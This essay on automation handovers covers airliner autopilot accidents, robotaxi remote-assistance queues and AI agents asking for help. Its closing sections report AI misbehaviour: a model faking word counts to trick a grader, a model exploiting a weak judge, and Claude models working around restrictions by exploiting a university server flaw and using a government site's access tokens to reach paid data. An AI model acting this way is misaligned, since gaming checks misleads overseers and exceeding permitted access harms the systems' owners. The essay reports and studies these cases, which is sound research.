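Under Regulation 157, a car must check that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention before it gives up control. American aviation rules focus more on the state of the aircraft at the handover. An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it, and when it disconnects, the pilots suddenly have to make the full correction themselves.

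Suppose an airliner loses an engine on its right wing. The left engines still push, so the aircraft tends to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot keeps the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. As long as

*autopilot's correction = disturbance*

the aircraft flies straight and its instruments look almost normal. If the disturbance outgrows the largest correction the autopilot can make, the aircraft starts to roll, slowly at first, because only the difference between the two is acting on it. If the autopilot then disconnects, its correction drops to zero and the pilots have to replace all of it immediately.

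### China Airlines 006

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how this happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP on 19 February 1985. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the others. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped producing power.

Pilots normally counter uneven thrust with the rudder, but this autopilot couldn't move it. It could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll, and could turn the control wheel no more than about 23 degrees. Correcting this way made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. The table shows the flight recorder's data.

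| Seconds before disconnection | Wheel position | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 100 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 67 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 52 | At the limit | Level |
| 17 | Close to the limit | 23° right |
| 0 | 20° left | 64° right |

For most of this time, the crew could see little wrong except the falling airspeed. The attitude indicator showed the wings level or banked slightly to the left, away from the dead engine. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. Only the position of the control wheel showed that the autopilot was nearing the limit of what it could correct, but the captain's hands were not on the wheel and he did not normally include it in his instrument scan.

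In the last 50 seconds, the attitude indicator showed the growing bank to the right, but the captain was watching the airspeed indicator next to it. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, apparently without knowing how steeply the aircraft had banked.

The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds of the disconnection, but at ten seconds it was 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft rolled onto its back, pointed almost straight down and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

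The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", but it found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The report contains no new recommendations.

There is a good case for holding the crew responsible. They had more than three minutes, and crews on two earlier flights had dealt with the same engine losing power. The procedure in Boeing's training manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot with a firm hold on the controls. Trimming first removes most of the imbalance before the pilot takes over. The captain used no rudder before losing control.

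The autopilot was at its limit for 67 seconds, and a monitor that compared the wheel's position with that limit could have sounded an alarm. The NTSB's review of research and accidents found that people monitor automation poorly and that crews are reluctant to disconnect it. It cited two landings in which the aircraft ran off the end of the runway after crews kept using an automatic throttle that held a speed well above the one they had selected.

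### American Eagle 4184

*In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (NTSB, 1996) describes the crash of American Eagle 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, which killed all 68 people on board. The aircraft had been circling in icing conditions while waiting to approach Chicago, and was descending with the autopilot engaged when it suddenly rolled.

A ridge of ice had formed on the wing, behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the front edge and ahead of the ailerons. The crew had been circling with the flaps partly extended. When they retracted the flaps, the wing needed a steeper angle to the air to produce the same lift, and the airflow separated ahead of the ailerons. Air normally pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral, but now it pulled the aileron further away, which investigators call an aileron hinge moment reversal. The autopilot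 disconnected, and the aircraft made rapid, very large rolls that the crew had not commanded.

The NTSB found that a pilot would have needed 60 pounds of force (the weight of 27 kilograms) on the wheel to hold the wings level at the start of the reversal. It considered this within the certification standards. A pilot who expects such a force may be able to hold it, but this crew had no warning.

It is less clear here than on the China Airlines flight that the autopilot masked the problem. The ice built up gradually while the autopilot was flying, so the pilots could not feel any change through the controls. But the reversal was sudden, and an alarm for a sustained correction might have come too late or not at all. The crew needed to know earlier that the icing conditions were beyond those the aircraft was certified for.

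American and French investigators disagreed about whether the crew should have known about the danger. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, blamed the crew for not leaving the icing conditions and said the airline and its crews had been warned that severe icing could make the autopilot disconnect and the aircraft roll. The NTSB argued that an explicit warning in the flight manual about the reversal could have prevented the accident, according to Warwick on the aviation news site FlightGlobal. A warning in a manual is weak protection because it does not alert pilots when the dangerous condition occurs.

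### What the American rule requires

The FAA rewrote its autopilot rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, in 2006. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which contains the final rule, cites three accidents other than these two as the main history behind the rule. The rule covers new designs of large aircraft and some design changes, so older types can keep flying without meeting it.

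The current *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, requires a visual and an audible warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengages. The warning must be timely and distinct from all other cockpit warnings. The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) adds that the sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disengagement button. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply and is not binding. The rule on this warning doesn't require it to say why the autopilot disengaged.

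The rule limits the "transient", the disturbance to the controls or flight path that disengagement may cause. In normal conditions, the transient must be no more than minor and well within the crew's capabilities. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be significant and may cause non-fatal injuries. But recovery must never require exceptional skill, alertness or strength, or more force than a separate rule on controllability allows.

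Both accidents fall under the looser limit. The circular lists engine failure as an abnormal condition, and uneven icing and large-drop icing, which includes freezing drizzle, as rare conditions. A commenter objected that the proposed rule did not adequately address ice masking an aircraft's handling, and the FAA replied that the autopilot would have to meet the disengagement limits despite any masking.

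The circular's answer to masking is an alert before disengagement, which engineers call "bark before bite". It gives three situations in which the manufacturer should consider one:

- The autopilot is holding a sustained roll correction, for example because of uneven thrust, ice or fuel.
- The autopilot is holding a sustained pitch correction, for example because the automatic trim has failed.
- The aircraft has exceeded the bank or pitch angle at which the autopilot normally operates.

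On China Airlines 006, the roll-correction alert would have been much more useful than the bank-angle alert. An alert triggered when the wheel reached its limit would have sounded 67 seconds before the autopilot disconnection, when the aircraft was still banked slightly to the left. A bank-angle alert set at an illustrative 35 degrees would have sounded less than 17 seconds before it, when the roll was already speeding up.

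The circular also sets out how quickly test pilots should respond to a simulated autopilot failure. In cruise, they normally allow at least 1 second to recognise the failure, then wait another 3 seconds before acting. During an approach or a manoeuvre, the wait after recognition is only 1 second, presumably because pilots are paying closer attention. Movement of the control wheel alone should not count as recognition. This is a sensible lesson from an accident like China Airlines 006, though the FAA may not have had it in mind. In a slow failure during cruise, according to the circular, a sideways deviation may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank alarm.

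Pilots can also create an imbalance by pushing against an engaged autopilot. If the automatic trim works against them, the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages. During the rulemaking, the manufacturer Dassault objected to treating this as a normal event and stressed the pilot's responsibility to know the system. The FAA replied that pilots do not always disconnect the autopilot first, whatever their training, and that the result has to be safe. The circular therefore says that the autopilot should disengage when the pilot applies a significant force, about 25 pounds on some aircraft, and that a smaller sustained force must not create a hazard.

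### Air France 447

The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected for a good reason, with the aircraft close to level, but the crew still lost control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. As designed, the flight control system rejected the airspeed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with less protection against stalling.

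The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the main account of what followed. When the autopilot disconnected, the nose was about 2 degrees below level and the aircraft was starting to roll right. The pilot flying moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds, and the aircraft climbed rapidly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary. The stall warning sounded briefly twice.

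Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell from cruising altitude to the Atlantic within four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), and all 228 people on board died.

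The BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to the startle effect and emotional shock at the disconnection, "amplified" by a lack of training in the delicate handling that high-altitude flight requires. Startle explains the first few seconds better than the minutes that followed, when neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

The investigators also criticized the information given to the crew. The computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but no display made this clear. The flight director, a set of bars that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared, and may have led the crew to think that their nose-up inputs were right. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the system to accept as valid, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could bring the warning back.

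Section 25.1329 is unlikely to have prevented this accident, because the crew got a warning and the aircraft needed only small corrections. The circular's timing assumptions would not have helped much either, because they account for a pilot's delay in responding but not for an immediate, incorrect response.

### Warning early and handing over in stages

China Airlines 006 is the strongest case for warning pilots while the autopilot is still compensating. An alert set at half the autopilot's maximum correction, about 11 degrees of wheel, would have sounded 100 to 130 seconds before the disconnection. An alert this early would cause more false alarms, for instance in turbulence or with slightly uneven fuel, and the circular's guidance is to avoid nuisance alerts. Sounding it only after the correction has lasted several seconds would prevent many of these, and a problem that develops this slowly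 leaves time for the delay.

A warning should also tell the crew what has failed and what still works. On Air France 447, a message that airspeed was unreliable but attitude and engines were normal would have pointed the pilots towards the right procedure. The China Airlines crew needed to know whether their attitude indicators still worked. As the aircraft rolled over, the captain compared his indicator with the first officer's and the standby instrument, and all three agreed. This meant they were probably right, but the crew believed that all three had failed. A missing alert can also mislead a crew, as happened with the 737 MAX.

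Removing automation in stages gives pilots less to take over at once. Under the circular, the autopilot should preferably stay engaged when the aircraft is out of balance, and an alert should come well before any automatic disengagement. Boeing's procedure of trimming the rudder first follows the same idea. The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust and some of the stall protection together. An autopilot without airspeed data could in principle hold the nose angle and thrust steady for a while as the pilots worked out what had happened, if its other sensors were working correctly.

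Staged handover has limits, though. It was not possible on American Eagle 4184 once the aileron had reversed. It also helps only if the pilots know which tasks they now have. The China Airlines captain took over in stages, switching off the mode that held altitude about 20 seconds before the autopilot itself, but he kept watching the airspeed while the autopilot still controlled roll, where the problem was.

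### Training, and how far drivers resemble pilots

Training pilots for a failure does not guarantee that they will respond well when that failure surprises them. The China Airlines captain had handled an engine failure or shutdown on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, but he had never had one in the air. A pilot in a simulator usually expects something to go wrong, whereas this captain was almost ten hours into an uneventful flight. His airline's simulator training did not include recovery from unusual attitudes, and the NTSB found that the major American airlines' programmes were similar. The American Eagle crew also had no training in recovering from the kind of upset they experienced, and the Air France copilots had none in flying by hand at high altitude.

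These gaps make a reasonable case for practising unexpected failures, including ones that pilots must first diagnose, but they do not show how much such practice would help. Accident reports also describe only the handovers that ended badly, and the FAA noted in 2006 that current-generation autopilots had flown safely for millions of hours.

The comparison with car drivers is useful mainly for masking and startle. A car that steers steadily against a deflating tyre can leave its driver with the same sudden imbalance when it hands back control, and drivers have no training that would make startle less likely. The car should therefore report a sustained steering correction while it can still make that correction.

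Airline pilots in cruise have much more time to regain control than drivers do. They are on duty at the controls, usually with a colleague who can notice a mistake, and their altitude gives them room to recover. China Airlines 006 fell more than 30,000 feet and still landed safely, while a car can leave its lane in a second or two. The 4 seconds that the FAA allows for a response in cruise would be too short for many drivers who had been reading. But drivers regularly practice steering by hand, and a car can stop, unlike an aircraft.

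## When one operator answers for many machines

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so when it meets a situation it cannot handle, it slows down or stops and sends a question to a remote assistant. One remote assistant can serve dozens of vehicles, provided that they don't all need help at once.

### Advising and driving from a distance

Motional, an American robotaxi company, gives the example of a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops, sends a remote assistant a view of the scene and proposes a plan. The assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the manoeuvre safe.

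Motional was one of seven companies that wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026 about their remote staff. Markey's office published the letters together, beginning with one from the driverless lorry company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Nearly all the companies stress that their staff only advise and that the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking.

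Communication delay matters far more in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes over the link, than in remote assistance. Suppose the video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 250 to return. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that half second, before counting the operator's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the investigation report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

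Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its operators drive a car directly, as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and can't exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, the car in the example would travel 2.2 metres during the delay. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a more limited tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

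Half a second hardly matters when a car is stationary and waiting for advice. The greater risk is that the advice is wrong or out of date. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it has much less to check against when the advice answers a question it couldn't resolve itself.

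### The staffing queue

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles sends one request an hour and an answer takes one minute on average. That makes 16.7 requests a minute, enough to keep 16.7 operators busy. With 20 operators on duty, each is busy 83% of the time.

The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait. With *c* operators and an average of *a* of them busy,

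*P(wait) = T / (S + T)*

*T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)*

*S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ / (c − 1)!*

*average wait = P(wait) × answer time / (c − a)*

Here *a* is 16.7 and *c* is 20, so about a third of requests wait, and the average wait over all requests is 6 seconds. But 10% more requests would raise the average wait to 22 seconds, and 20% more would leave the operators no spare capacity.

If requests triple, 50 arrive each minute and the operators answer 20. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 vehicles are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. (The real backlog would be somewhat smaller, since a vehicle that is stuck waiting sends no new requests.) When requests return to normal, the operators can clear only 3.3 more than arrive each minute, so the backlog takes another hour and a half to clear.

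The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that answer times follow a particular probability distribution, and that any operator can take any request. Waymo matches each request to an agent with the right certification, which splits the pool of operators and makes waits longer than the formula predicts. The independence assumption is the most likely to fail badly, because whatever confuses one vehicle will often confuse every vehicle nearby.

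### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog.

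According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume. Cars that had requested confirmation waited, some of them at the intersection, until someone answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Many cars must have stopped more than once, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the number of stops when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

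*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It considers both this count and its count of delayed buses and trams incomplete.

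People trying to report stopped cars had to wait in a second queue. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already made five calls during another emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A slowly clearing backlog would produce this pattern, but the power was still out, which could also explain it. The backlog doesn't explain every case, because firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests.

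At a city hearing in March 2026, a supervisor questioned Waymo's reliance on operators in the Philippines, and a company manager replied that their location had made no difference. The manager was probably right about the delay, because an overseas link adds only about a tenth of a second in each direction and the cars were waiting for minutes.

### What the companies told the Senate

Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. They answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, though evidently not at the dark signals, where they waited for an answer.

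| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | If nobody answers or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Not given |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Moves to or stays in a safe position and stops |
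| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Looks for a safe place to pull over if the link fails |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |

None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 assistants are enough, because the queue depends on the request rate and the answer time as much as on the number of vehicles.

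Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas staff need only a driving licence from the country where they work. Waymo answers that it trains them on local American road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. The school bus case makes the objection reasonable, since a foreign driving test may not cover the rule involved, but the office did not know whether the assistant in that case had an American licence. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

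Waymo's assistants each answer one request, usually within seconds, then return to a general pool rather than watching particular cars. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, but they start each request with no knowledge of the scene. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes the same difficulty on highly automated warships, where an operator called in at short notice may first have to work out where and how they are needed. If the ship is damaged, the operator may not have the time for this that an assistant has with a stationary car.

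### California's rules

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules set licensing qualifications and permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

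The California Department of Motor Vehicles' summary of the rules mentions no minimum number of assistants per vehicle, but the department can now restrict the size of a company's fleet. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so after a series of blocked roads in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet cut with Cruise, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

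Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and whether it involved several of their vehicles at once. But the definition covers only a vehicle that stops in an active traffic lane and then needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. If a car blocked an ambulance for 15 minutes while waiting for an answer and then drove on, the company would not have to report it as an immobilization. The utilities commission counts stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for that data, and San Francisco wants the commission to reject such claims.

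San Francisco's mayor has asked the state for stricter rules than the new ones, KQED reports, and a city supervisor is looking into another traffic breakdown, which happened on 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect.

### Drones that ask when their vision is unreliable

Waymo's cars sometimes ask for confirmation even when they could confidently proceed. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose a more selective approach for search-and-rescue drones that look for people in a river. Each drone would track how confident its vision software is that it has found a person, and whether that software is reliable in the current conditions.

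The second check combines two familiar warning signs for a neural network: disagreement between predictions, here from one network with random parts switched off each time, and distance from the training images. If few of those images show snow, for example, the drone should distrust its vision in snow. The drone then follows one of three rules:

- If confidence is high and the vision is reliable, it starts tracking the person and notifies the operator.
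- If confidence is high but the vision is unreliable, it sends a high-priority alert and asks for permission to start tracking.
- If confidence is moderate, it sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its current task.

With a confidence threshold of 0.4, a drone that scores a sighting at 0.43 would act alone in good conditions but check with the operator first in snow. The operator could approve or reject the sighting, or request more images. If several drones sent alerts at once, the system would rank them, and the waiting drones would act on their own assessments until the operator could confirm or overrule them.

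This is a design proposal. Abraham and colleagues had built parts of it, including a weather classifier, but had not tested the thresholds or the complete system. One weakness they do not discuss is that snow falls on all the drones together, so they would all start requesting permission at the same time. The reliability check would reduce requests on ordinary days, but the remaining requests would be concentrated in the worst conditions, much as they were during the San Francisco blackout.

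### Comparing the remedies

Reducing the number of requests requires no extra staff. In the queue example, requests during the surge would have to fall by 60%, from 50 a minute to 20, just to stop the backlog from growing. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up 6%, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These shares do not show how far the total number of interactions fell. Removing a confirmation check also removes whatever protection it gave, so deciding whether to remove one means weighing errors in the same way as when setting an alarm threshold.

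Prioritizing requests helps the most urgent cases with very little downside. Suppose that 5 of the 50 requests a minute are urgent and go to the front of the queue. An operator becomes free every 3 seconds on average, so an urgent request waits about 4 seconds. The backlog still grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new routine request would wait 20 minutes instead of 15. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system of this general kind. Such a system works only if someone knows which cars are in the way of an ambulance, and the people who knew this were on hold on the night of the power cut.

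Enough spare staff can handle a surge in requests. In the example, 55 operators would keep the average wait below 5 seconds even with triple the requests, but on a normal day they would be busy only 30% of the time. Companies can instead call in extra people, which takes time. Waymo has added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that it can act sooner. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. This limits demand before the queue grows too long, but cars already on the road still need somewhere to go.

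Making vehicles safe while they wait should take priority, because it doesn't depend on predicting how many will need help at once. A taxi that waits 15 minutes in a parking space inconveniences its passenger, but one that waits in an intersection can block a fire engine. Aurora requires that its lorries stay safe even if a remote assistant never responds. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the San Francisco jams show why the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Smith considers a system Level 4 if it either keeps moving safely or reaches that condition while it waits for help.

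Pulling over is not always possible. A car that has asked for guidance on crossing at a dark signal may have to make that crossing to reach a free space, and a few hundred cars may not all find one. The Cruise crash also showed that moving to the roadside can be the wrong response. A company could instead set a time limit, after which the car treats the signal as a four-way stop and proceeds cautiously. Waymo's cars successfully treated dark signals as four-way stops thousands of times that day, but the crossings that prompted a request may have been harder.

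An earthquake would be a more severe test than a blackout because it could cut off mobile networks as well as power, and no number of assistants could help without a connection. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and test them in exercises with the city.

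## AI agents that report their own failures and ask for help

An AI agent waiting for an answer usually holds up only its own task, whereas a waiting robotaxi can block a fire engine. The agent can stop between steps, and its files stay as they are until somebody replies. Harm may be hours or days away, compared with 11 seconds for the driver in the opening example. The difficulties for an agent are detecting that something has gone wrong and reporting it truthfully.

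Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to update 4,000 prices from a supplier's spreadsheet and draft an email telling customers about the changes. The agent can malfunction in several ways. The spreadsheet may fail to open. The prices may be in dollars with no exchange rate given, and the agent may guess a rate from memory. It may lack permission to change the price database. It may also exceed its instructions by sending the email instead of leaving it as a draft.

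Ordinary software can detect when an agent fails to open a spreadsheet or lacks a permission, because both produce error messages. Guessing an exchange rate produces no error message. If the agent sends an email by mistake, the mail server logs it, but somebody has to compare the log with the agent's instructions to recognize the mistake.

A car can have a separate monitor that reports a dead radar, but an AI agent's account of its work normally comes from the same language model that did the work. If the model misread the instructions, it will probably misread them again when it describes what it did, so the report will be wrong. The model may also have evidence of a failure and leave it out of the report, or invent a different failure. Either kind of false report can look exactly like an accurate report of successful work.

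### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its benchmark AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A model can answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. The firm then calculates

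*hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions the model did not answer correctly*

When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its high setting and 64% for xAI's Grok 4.

A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than any other model in the test, and about 41% incorrectly. GPT-5.1 had a lower rate, but it answered only 39% correctly and about 49% incorrectly. The rate is still the right measure for someone who relies on the model to report its own ignorance, because it is the share of failures that the model doesn't report. A rate of 88% therefore corresponds to a diagnostic coverage of 12%.

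Scoring rules can encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. The index that Artificial Analysis publishes with this benchmark deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Even that penalty is too lenient for the wholesaler, since one bad exchange rate would make 4,000 prices wrong. An agent with a search tool could look up the rate, but only if it recognised that it didn't know the rate already.

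### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried rewarding a model for admitting its faults. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession", in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

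During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Four OpenAI researchers quoted in Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated on the task can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward for cheating, so it has no incentive to hide anything in the confession.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, but one sentence labelled 12 has 20. OpenAI interprets the labels as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

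OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as broken instructions, invented facts and cheating. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not of the faulty ones. To find how many faults went unreported, one has to divide:

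*share of faults unreported = 4.4% / share of answers with a fault*

The 4.4% can't be used as a general estimate of how often a model conceals or overlooks a mistake, because it doesn't account for how many answers contained a fault. The share of faults that went unreported would be 8.8% if half the answers contained one, and 22% if only a fifth did.

A second experiment better supports the idea behind the method. OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit this judge, so its answers seemed to improve but were getting worse according to a stronger evaluator. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one consistent enough to pass the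 judge. If so, the method can work even when nobody knows for certain whether an answer broke the rules.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the unreported faults to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore help most with faults that the model can recognise when asked. A model that mistakes its guessed exchange rate for a fact, for example, would not report the guess. Models also sometimes confess to a fault in a compliant answer.

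OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little training data and computation by its standards. A confession also comes after the answer, so the wholesaler would learn about the email only after it had gone out.

### How often an agent stops to ask

An agent can prevent a mistake by asking before it acts. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 500,000 sessions and compared how often the agent asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work the agent does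 before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
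| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops concern a malfunction. The clearest case is the 12% in which the agent asked for credentials or access it lacked. The most common reason for stopping, a choice between approaches, is closer to asking for a preference than to reporting a malfunction.

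In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or a correction, and in some of those turns the agent should presumably have asked first. But users can only interrupt an error they notice, so the data can't be used to measure how often the agent carried on when it should have stopped. Measuring that would take a controlled test in which the researchers know in advance which tasks require the agent to ask a question. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect how often it asks. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude itself did the sorting.

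The agent's own requests for help matter more as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge's sources thought a person could watch an uneventful process.

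### Working around an obstacle

In October 2026, Anthropic described cases in which its models should have stopped but didn't. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one evaluation, after a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to complete the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 obtained a local government's paid property data by using access tokens that the government's website sends to every visitor's browser.

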